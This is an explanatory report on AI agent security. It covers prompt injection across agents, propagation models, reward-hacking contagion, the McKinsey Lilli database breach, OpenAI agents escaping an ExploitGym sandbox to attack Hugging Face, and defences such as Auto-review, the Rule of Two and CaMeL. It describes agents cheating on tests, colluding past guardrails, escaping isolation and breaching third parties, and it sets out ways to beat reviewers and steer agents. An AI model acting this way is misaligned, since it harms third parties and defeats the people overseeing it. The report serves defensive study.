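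The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads (The Hacker News, 2026). The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reports this as roughly 4,000 developer systems, but the number of machines is less certain because one machine can download a package more than once. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no malicious code in the release. It is not certain how the thief got the token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly exploited" the injection, and the discoverer calls the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in.

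The Next Web fairly concludes that the model's defences are inconsistent, but the cases differed in ways other than luck. The reviewer ran on a newer model, and hackerbot-claw asked it to do things no reviewer should do, such as faking an approval. The injection against Cline's agent presented its command as a routine step needed to finish the job. Two refusals are also weak evidence of safety, because a reviewer that fell for 30% of such attempts would still refuse two independent ones in a row about half the time.

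The agents differed more clearly in what they could do once fooled. Cline wrote that giving a model this kind of command access while it reads untrusted text amounts to giving every GitHub user the same access. Any future agent in that role will have read-only access and no ability to run commands. Cline hasn't tried to fix the problem with a better filter.

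## Trust between agents and the spread of a compromise

Removing an agent's dangerous permissions, as Cline did, helps less if the agent can ask another agent to act for it. Suppose Ana's reviewing agent can no longer merge code, but she adds a release agent that merges whatever the reviewer approves. Ben's note fools the reviewer into telling the release agent that the change has passed a security check and is ready to merge.

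The release agent has little reason to object. The message arrives through a channel that Ana set up, so the filters that scan outside text may never check it. Ana also authorized the reviewer to say what is ready, which makes the request a normal part of the release agent's job. Because the release agent never sees Ben's note, it can't tell that the claim about a security check came from the person who wants the code merged. Even if a filter did scan the message, it would find one plain sentence, without the wording that might have given Ben away.

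### The same command from a document and from a fellow agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested how much an agent's response to a malicious request depends on who sends it. They tried to make agents running on 18 models install malware. In one set-up, the user typed the request to an agent that had a command line. In another, the agent read a document in which the request was hidden as white text on a white background. In a third, an agent with no command line read the poisoned document and passed the command to an agent that had one.

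Of the 18 models, 17 ran the malware when the user typed the command, 15 when the same command came from a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent.

The 100% figure is the share of models that ran the malware at least once in up to 18 trials. A model that failed in only 10% of independent trials would still have an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable after 18 trials. But the sender also affected the success rate of individual prompts. The most effective prompt delivered through a document succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 100% for the most effective one sent by a fellow agent.

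Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment doesn't fully separate trust from two other explanations. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so it may have been following its role. The poisoned document also used urgent, manipulative language to persuade the first agent, which then passed on only the bare command. This may have helped the attack by removing signs of manipulation that the second agent could have noticed.

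Restricting the second agent's tools helped in one case. When the researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds, the second agent took the network address it needed from the message and ignored the malicious part. The same tool didn't stop the attack when the request came from a user or a document. When the researchers used a tool with an option to run other programs, the attack through a fellow agent worked again on all three models.

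### One compromised agent in a team of seven

An instruction may have to pass through several agents before it does damage. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager, and an engineer that controlled a robot. Once the team had started work, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five agents, chosen at random. The attack succeeded if an agent ordered the robot to mix chemicals that would explode.

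With no defence, 23% of runs ended in an explosion. The agents mostly passed on new versions of the instruction, so a filter that looked for the original text could have missed them. In one run, the compromised agent, Faraday, presented the dangerous mixture as an urgent order from a client. Two messages later, the manager treated the attacker's false claim as an approved procedure, telling the engineer to prepare the robot and follow the safety protocols "as confirmed with Faraday".

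The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, added a false memory in which the agent had received a malicious request and handled it safely. Each defence had a passive version, which encouraged agents to refuse, and an active version, which also encouraged them to stop the attack from spreading. To measure whether the defences made agents less cooperative, the researchers separately sent them harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

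| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions made the agents less useful to one another. On one version of GPT-4o, both passive and active instructions prevented every explosion, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instructions and to 17% with the active ones. On GPT-3.5, the safety instructions made explosions more common.

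The vaccines had no measurable downside, so the "tax" in the paper's title is avoidable. But the passive vaccine's average benefit is small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-4o mini failed in half of its runs with or without it. The models are all old, each combination of model and defence was tested in 36 runs, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defences. A vaccine is just text added to the model's input, and adaptive attacks have beaten other defences of that kind.

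### Agents with email, files and memory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six live agents built with OpenClaw. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, files, persistent memory and a command line. Twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses. The results are individual cases, so they show what can happen but not how often.

One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash's memory held a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. He later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways, and Ash followed the new rules when someone reminded it of them. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members. A filter that scanned the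 document when Ash first saved the link would have found nothing harmful.

Ash also sent the link to another agent without anyone telling it to, which gave the researcher a possible route to that agent. Shapira and colleagues document that Ash shared the link, but they don't document any harmful action by the agent that received it.

An agent's suspicion of someone in one channel didn't always carry over to another. When a researcher changed his display name to match that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed the trick because his account number hadn't changed. But when he opened a new private channel, Ash had no record there of the earlier attempt and accepted him as its owner. He got Ash to delete its memory files and change who had administrative access. In a later test, an impostor got Ash to email all its contacts a false accusation against someone.

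The agents resisted other attacks. One refused to post a fake system announcement after decoding it and finding instructions meant to spread to other agents. Communication between agents can also spread warnings. Without being told to, another agent, Doug, warned a fellow agent, Mira, that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira stopped complying.

Agreement between agents can be misleading. Two agents, Doug and Mira, both rejected an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's chat account. They were right, but they had checked by messaging that same account. If someone had really stolen it, the thief could have reassured them both.

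### Checks at the boundaries between agents

Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), in which defences at the boundaries between six agents analysing financial documents cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. Achieving that rate required four defences working together. The researchers tested 14 attack routes with 50 texts for each, and the 4.2% is an average over all the routes, only four of which use messages between agents.

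| Defence | Success through tool results | Success through agents' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 43% | 31% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 43% | 2.8% |
| Filters at every agent's boundary | 9.5% | 31% |
| Tools limited by role | 34% | 31% |
| Monitoring for unusual message patterns | 38% | 24% |
| All four defences | 4.6% | 1.2% |

Signing had by far the largest effect on messages between agents. With a digital signature, the receiver can check who sent a message and reject forgeries. But a compromised agent can sign a malicious message with its own valid key. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out, a signature identifies the author of a message but doesn't make its content safe. If Ana's reviewer repeats Ben's claim, the reviewer's signature will be genuine. Signing may therefore have helped so much because many of the test attacks were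 forgeries, not messages from compromised agents.

An agent that receives a message needs to know what the sender may influence as well as who the sender is, even when the sender is honest. *CARI* (2026), which studies attacks that pass between the agents of different software developers, gives the example of a developer who sends a colleague diagnostic information. The colleague's agent may need the information to fix a bug, but it shouldn't let the information change the colleague's passwords or file permissions.

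The filters had no effect on attacks in agents' messages, even though they ran at every boundary, and Paul and Nandy don't explain why. They also wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. If these errors were independent, a job with 15 messages between agents would have at least one false alarm about 29% of the time.

The results also call for caution because the models date from 2024 and the researchers refined their attacks against the original prompts but not against the new defences. An attacker who knew about the defences would probably do better. The published results for the four categories of attack also average about 3.2%, not 4.2%, when weighted by the number of routes, though the reduction is large either way.

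### When a compromise dies out

A simple model shows how such a reduction could affect the spread of an attack. Suppose each compromised agent sends a malicious instruction to k other agents, and each of them falls for it with probability q. The average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise is

R = kq

If R is above 1, the number of new compromises tends to grow with each step, and if it is below 1, the outbreak dies out. For q, the table uses Paul and Nandy's overall success rates or a rate calculated from them.

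| Situation | k | q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 5 | 31.2% | 1.56 |
| All four defences | 5 | 4.2% | 0.21 |
| All four defences, with a larger audience | 24 | 4.2% | 1.01 |
| All four defences, with six tries at each agent | 5 | 22.7% | 1.13 |

When R is 0.21, a compromised agent compromises no others about 81% of the time, and an outbreak that starts with one agent spreads to about 0.27 more on average. When R is 1.56, an average of about nine agents are newly compromised at the fifth step, although about 28% of outbreaks still die out by chance.

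The last two rows show how the same defences could become inadequate. An agent that posts in a busy channel may reach 24 others at once. An agent with a lasting memory may repeat the instruction every time it talks to a colleague, and six independent tries would push R above 1.

The model assumes that every agent has the same k and q, that a compromised agent always passes the instruction on, and that nobody notices and shuts it down. It also assumes a network large enough for the attack to keep reaching new agents, whereas a system of six has only five others to infect. The values of q come from Paul and Nandy, who measured whether an agent exceeded its role, not whether it then infected another. If only half of the compromised agents passed the instruction on, R would halve.

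The least realistic assumption may be that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which agents running on the same model tended to make the same choices. In an extreme case, 4.2% of malicious texts might fool every agent and the rest might fool none. The average success rate would be the same as in the table, but one of the successful texts could be enough to compromise the whole network.

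### Spread without an attacker

Bad behaviour can also spread when nobody is attacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent was counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

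Vaid found that only 7% of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents on the same model into teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated, even though the shared record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The agents seem to have treated the acceptance rule as permission to cheat, even though their instructions forbade it.

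Agents copy a cheat partly because it seems permitted and partly because it shows them how to pass the test. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer correctly rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. The rejected code was still there for them to learn from, and Vaid suggests testing whether removing it would help.

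An injection filter has nothing to detect here, because the record contains no hidden instruction and no message that pretends to come from someone else. A signature would correctly show that a teammate wrote the code, and the system really did accept it. A reviewer can look for the cheating itself, but must know the rules of the task and recognise when code breaks them.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, the share who cheated three rounds after the first exposure to a planted cheater was 30% without warnings and 12% with them. Seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test also made agents more likely to cheat, which may explain some of this cheating.

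The habit of cheating didn't always last. In one experiment, agents moved on to a second problem with an empty shared record. The cheating rate was 70% among agents that could see an accepted cheat during the first problem, and 32% among the rest. But the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

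The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw one. Vaid notes that another study found the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's behaviour in one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

Agents may also team up to get around safety restrictions. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports that they could do this easily when the company Emergence AI ran eight simulations to test how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. A filter designed to find an outsider's hidden commands could miss such a plan if the agents making it are all authorised to talk to one another.

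### From simulations to deployed systems

In simulations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label, so the experiments are good evidence that the labels affected copying. They don't show how often this happens in companies, where most tests are presumably correct. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Simulations of whole societies are harder to interpret because small early differences can greatly change later events. An earlier Emergence AI project, Emergence World, ran one simulated town for each of four models and one with a mixture of models. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulation and ran the same set-up three times, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. A difference between two single runs may therefore be due more to chance than to the models.

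Some evidence also comes from outside simulations. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents met in a shared store of software packages during the Hugging Face incident, and that most of the agents active there joined the attack. In the AISI incident, separate runs of one model coordinated and interfered with one another through public code repositories. These agents affected real systems, but they were in tests with some safeguards deliberately relaxed, so we can't infer from these incidents how often agents in ordinary use would do the same.

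An operator can better estimate how far a compromise would spread through its own system by testing it. It could plant a harmless instruction in one agent's input, such as to add a particular word to every report, and count how many other agents start following it. The result would depend on the instruction chosen, but the count would include agents reached through channels the operator had forgotten about.

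## Attacks on the software around an AI

An operator can check every message its agents receive and still lose control of them, because an attacker can change the software around an agent without sending it any text. Suppose Ben stops using notes and gets the password for the server where Ana's reviewing agent runs. He adds a line to the agent's instruction file telling it to approve any change from his account. Ana's filter scans only the code and descriptions that people submit to her project, so Ben's line never passes through it.

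Ana's other guardrails may even help Ben, because his line is now one of the operator's instructions, and the model gives those the most weight. A guard model that compares the agent's actions with its instructions will find that they match.

An attacker can get the same kind of access through a database or a data pipeline, which is the software that fetches and converts files before any model uses them. The attacker needs a mistake in the code or a valid credential, such as a password or access key, but doesn't have to persuade a model of anything, so a filter on conversation has nothing to block.

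### What an intruder can change

An intruder with enough access can alter any of these parts of an AI system:

| Part | What it does | What a change could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Set the model's task and limits | Redirect every later conversation |
| Memory | Carries notes from one session to the next | Make an agent rely on an approval nobody gave |
| Retrieved documents | Supply passages the system looks up to answer a question | Put false figures into the answers |
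| Tools | Carry out the model's decisions | Make a harmless command do damage, or return false results |
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Change its behaviour in situations the intruder chooses |

Some of these changes are much easier to find than others. Instructions are short, so anyone who compares them with a saved copy will spot a new line. A false figure in one of a million documents could go unnoticed for years. A model using a corrupted tool can make the right decision and still cause harm. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an attempt of this kind, in which agents under test stored their own software under the name of a trusted program. A machine that requested the trusted program could have received theirs instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

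A model's weights are probably the hardest part to alter usefully, because no single number in them corresponds to a rule. An intruder would normally retrain a copy of the model and replace the original with it. The operator can detect the swap by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the one on record. This check works only if the intruder couldn't also change the record.

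Guardrails are software too. An intruder might raise a classifier's threshold until it blocks nothing, or switch off the log that would have recorded the change.

### CodeWall's test of McKinsey's chatbot

CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, used an AI agent to attack the consulting firm McKinsey in February 2026 and published the result in March. The agent targeted Lilli, an internal chatbot that searches the firm's research and answers questions for its 43,000 employees. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name and gained read and write access to Lilli's entire production database within two hours. The Stack puts the cost of the model use at $20.

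The agent got in without conversing with Lilli. It used SQL injection, an old attack that parameterised queries are meant to prevent. Lilli's developers had parameterised the values in users' search requests but not the names of the fields, which a visitor could also supply. The part of the system that accepted these requests was one of 22 that required no login. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

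CodeWall reports that the agent found 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the documents Lilli searches. It also found 95 sets of system prompts and model settings. The prompts set how Lilli answered, how it cited sources and what it refused. The agent could write to the database that held them, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, for example to make Lilli give subtly wrong financial advice or ignore its limits.

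CodeWall says an attacker could have done this. It doesn't report changing a prompt itself, and it says its testing was limited to confirming the flaws. McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed the issue within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

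Consultants discuss their clients in Lilli, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile if the agent read millions of messages. It may instead have read a few records and counted the rest, which would fit both accounts better. BeyondMachines reports that independent analysts raised this possibility because CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of how much it had retrieved. The companies also disagree about the 728,000 files on CodeWall's list. CodeWall says anyone who knew where to look could download them, while McKinsey said the underlying files were stored separately and never at risk, according to ig.technology.

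CodeWall sells security testing, and at least one of its warnings is overstated. It says a modified prompt leaves no log trail, but a database can record every change if its owner turns that feature on. McKinsey's statement covers client data and doesn't mention the prompts.

Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, told The Stack that this "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". He is right about the cause, but he also pointed out that an intruder who can change Lilli's system prompts can change how it reasons for every employee who uses it, which makes the consequences worse than those of an ordinary data theft.

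The choice of target also shows that restricting an attacking agent to consenting targets is a weak guardrail if the attacker decides what counts as consent. CodeWall says its agent suggested McKinsey because the firm had a public policy for reporting security flaws, which kept the test "within guardrails". Price had asked for organisations with such policies, and he considers McKinsey's policy explicit permission to test. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the access as unauthorised.

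### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

Hugging Face became a target in July 2026 without anyone choosing it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and prove it by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. The agents ran on isolated machines with no direct internet access and with OpenAI's production classifiers off. They could install software only through an internal package service, which fetched it from the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes the following sequence of events.

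| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave one another notes on the package service and use it to reach the internet; an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents; on-call staff decide the test needn't stop |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service; they rebuild it and resume testing |
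| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
| July 19–21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate; it makes the connection on July 20 and announces it the next day |

So Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

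OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research study the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

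Most of the attacking agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but the successful ones let them run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gain administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and download four private code repositories.

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as a search for test solutions. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. These agents had worked out the flags by other means but believed the scorer would check how. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts much of this account and adds that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on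 the message board.

Hugging Face hosts AI models, so an attacker with other aims might have tried to replace one. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary in which the company said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests. The agents did alter a private code repository and propose a change to it, but the change never reached production.

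The agents were looking for something else, so these findings don't show that the hosted models were out of reach. The agents also held back in some ways. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud services used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face couldn't have counted on the attackers to be this cautious.

### Would OpenAI's production guardrails have stopped it?

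OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". The report gives separate evidence for OpenAI's classifiers, its instructions to the model and a second model that reviews actions.

The classifiers would have flagged the agents' output on ExploitGym, presumably because the test consists of hacking tasks. This doesn't show that they can distinguish the assigned attack from an attack on a third party, since they would probably have stopped both.

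The evidence about instructions is more informative. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. With the system prompt and harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline. In a shorter account, OpenAI reports a similar drop, of more than 100 times, but attributes it to the ChatGPT harness. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not report the underlying rates.

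A hundredfold drop would prevent most attacks, but the few that remain may be enough to cause serious harm. If 40% of 10,000 runs attacked outside systems at baseline, 40 runs would still do so after the drop. In July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent posted a reproduction on the message board, hundreds of agents dropped other work to use it. But the agents recruited one another, so the collective might never have formed if far fewer had been willing to take part.

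The reviewer, called Auto-review, is a separate agent that allows or denies the coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment it works in. OpenAI ran Auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues had earlier tested it on artificial cases of overeager agents that, for example, moved data without permission or weakened security settings (*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). It denied 90.3% of these cases and approved about 99% of the requests in OpenAI's real traffic.

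The value of such a reviewer depends on how many agents are trying. Suppose an intrusion takes five dangerous steps and the reviewer misses 9.7% of such actions, each independently. One agent with one try at each step would succeed about once in 116,000 attempts (0.097⁵). Now suppose 50 agents try each step and share whatever works. At least one gets through a given step 99.4% of the time, and the group completes all five steps 97% of the time:

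(1 − 0.903⁵⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.97

Extra agents will help less than this if the reviewer tends to make the same decision about the same action. The group would also collect about 45 denials at every step, a clear warning to anyone watching, and Auto-review stops a run after repeated denials.

Trębacz and colleagues caution against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. Their own testers misled it into approving commands. It also can't see what an agent does inside the sandbox, and in July the agents began by attacking a service they were allowed to use from inside it.

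OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had let the test continue after the alert of June 27. Hugging Face had a similar problem. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the company's systems didn't raise the priority of its alerts as they should have, so nobody connected them during the attack.

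All these results come from the developer, which tested its safeguards on an attack it had already studied. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but its investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were.

Even if the results are accurate, they apply only to agents whose operators leave the guardrails on. OpenAI turned them off for a legitimate test, and a criminal can avoid them by using an open-weight model. Codex users can also choose a full-access mode without the reviewer. Hugging Face had no control over any of these choices. When it disclosed the intrusion, it didn't know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, but commercial guardrails had blocked its own responders. OpenAI's evidence therefore suggests that its ordinary customers are much less likely to cause such an incident by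 accident, but it gives other potential targets little reason to feel safe from a deliberate attacker.

### Controls that fail together

OpenAI's test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, and it let them install only the software they needed. But every agent could reach the same package service, and the service could reach the internet. By misusing it, the agents could communicate with one another and get onto the internet. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this bad design and a classic failure to separate systems, which security engineers have known about for decades.

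A simple calculation shows how much a shared weakness matters. Suppose a system has three controls, and an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past each one independently. The chance of getting past all three is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. Now suppose that all three depend on one component, and the attacker has a chance c of finding a flaw there that defeats them together. The total chance is

c + (1 − c) × 0.05³

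If c is 2%, the result is 2.01%, about 160 times higher than before. Adding a fourth control that depends on the same component would barely lower it. The operator would lower it far more by making one of the existing controls independent of that component.

Repairing one flaw in the shared component may not help for long either. In early July, OpenAI's staff blocked the route agents had taken to control the package service and removed the shared credential they had used. Agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed, because the service had other flaws and still gave them a connection to the internet.

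Lilli had another kind of shared weakness, because the prompts containing its guardrails were stored in the same database as the users' messages. According to CodeWall, the flaw that exposed the messages also let an attacker change the rules about what Lilli could disclose. Ana would have this problem if her filter, guard model and logs were all on the server whose password Ben obtained. If she sent the logs to another machine that the server's password doesn't open, Ben could still change her agent's instructions, but he couldn't erase the record of the change.

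Two AI models can share a weakness as well, especially if one is a copy of the other, so a model reviewing a copy of itself will probably miss some of the same problems. METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that a code change with an innocent-looking description was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying, but couldn't rule it out.

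OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once. It has added separate network restrictions around each high-risk sandbox and around the wider cluster. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, doubts that this will be enough. She told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months (Sabin, 2026, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*).

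Cotra wants developers to train models that aren't motivated to cheat. That training would be an independent safeguard, since a flaw in a package service can't undo it. But only the developer can provide it, and when a company in Hugging Face's position chooses its own controls, it has to assume the attacking model hasn't been trained this way.

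## Limits enforced outside the model

A company that can't rely on the attacking model's training, or on its own filters, can still limit what its agents can do after an attack has fooled them. Even an injection that rarely works may eventually fool Ana's reviewing agent if Ben keeps trying. But if the agent has no permission to merge code, it can't merge his change unless he also finds a flaw in the software that withholds the permission.

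Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A payroll program does the same few things every month, while an agent may get a different request every hour. Its operator can't list in advance every file and tool it will need, and so is tempted to grant access to everything that might be useful.

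### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for dangerous combinations of permissions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it states, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state, for example by editing a file or making a purchase, or communicate with the outside.

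An attacker can steal data through an injection only if the injected text can reach the agent, the agent can reach the data, and the data can get out. An agent whose task requires all three can still do the task, but only if a person or some other reliable check approves its actions.

Ana's reviewing agent started with all three. It read strangers' code, ran on a machine that held the project's keys, and could merge changes. She could remove any one of the three.

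| Property removed | What Ana would change | What Ben could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent reads only changes from contributors she trusts | Take over a trusted contributor's account |
| Sensitive access | The agent works on a copy of the project, on a machine without keys | Damage the copy |
| Changing state or communicating | The agent only gives Ana private advice | Fool the agent into giving bad advice |

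Letting an agent read only trusted contributors' changes would defeat its purpose in open-source projects, which depend on contributions from strangers. Meta suggests a similar restriction for an agent that writes code on a company's internal systems, where a filter can check who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it.

Deleting the keys doesn't remove all sensitive access, because the project is itself a sensitive system whose users will run whatever it contains. An agent that can merge code into the project has both sensitive access and the power to change state, so it has all three properties as soon as it reads Ben's note. To follow the rule, the agent has to work on a copy and leave the merging to somebody else.

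Ana therefore has to make the final decision herself, using advice that Ben may have influenced. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The company presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

Splitting the work between two agents doesn't avoid the problem. If the reviewer reads Ben's note and the release agent does the merging, each may seem to follow the rule, but the release agent is still processing untrustworthy input because the reviewer's message depends on the note. An agent that keeps notes between sessions has the same problem, because those notes may contain text from an earlier injection.

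### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The CaMeL design (Debenedetti et al., 2025) lets an agent keep its abilities but restricts how outside text can influence the way it uses them. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide the agent's work between a model that plans and a model that reads the outside text.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise this week's proposed changes and email the summary to Chloe, who helps run the project. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

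1. A planning model reads Ana's request and a description of the available tools, but not the proposed changes. It writes a short program that fetches the changes, has them summarised, looks up Chloe's address in Ana's contacts and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the changes and stores them under a name, without showing them to the planning model.
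3. The program passes the changes to a quarantined model, which writes the summary. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the changes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policies, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

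If Ben writes a note ordering the agent to merge his code, nothing happens, because the program contains no merge step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). It means the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible, and outside text can't add a new one.

The labels deal with a different attack. Suppose Ana asks the agent to send a private bug report to the author of the affected code, and the agent finds the author's address in a description that Ben wrote. Ben can put any address there. The program already includes sending the email, so only a policy about who may receive private reports can stop the report from going to the wrong person.

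Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Under a stricter policy, CaMeL solved 67%.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the summary is true. Ben's note can still cause the quarantined model to describe his change as harmless, and CaMeL will then deliver that false summary to Chloe as planned.

The design also gives weak protection when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a banking task that required this. The planning model wrote a program with a step for every tool, and the file's contents determined which ones were used. With the policies switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could use any of the tools.

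### Steering an agent down a path it already has

Suppose Ana asks the agent to review Ben's change and merge it if it is safe. The program now contains a merge step, which runs if the quarantined model answers "yes". Ben only has to get the model to give that answer, without adding a command of his own. A policy could forbid any merge that depends on outside text, but the code under review is outside text, so the agent could never merge anything.

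Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which studies it in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally looks again after every click, but under CaMeL the planning model has to prepare for everything that might appear. The average plan for these tasks had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

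A plan with more branches gives an attacker more branches to choose from. Nearly every plan for using the web includes a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent tried to close it and landed on a site the attacker controlled. The design also reduced performance to at most 57% of that of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks.

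*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defence called COBRA, which sets limits for each branch before the agent sees the screen. The interpreter then checks every web request and tool call against the current branch's limits. For example, a branch for closing a cookie notice shouldn't have to open an unfamiliar site. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks (98%) across four published benchmarks. This should work well when the branch's task doesn't involve the harmful action, but it can't help Ana much, because her "safe" branch is meant to merge.

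### Extending CaMeL to several agents

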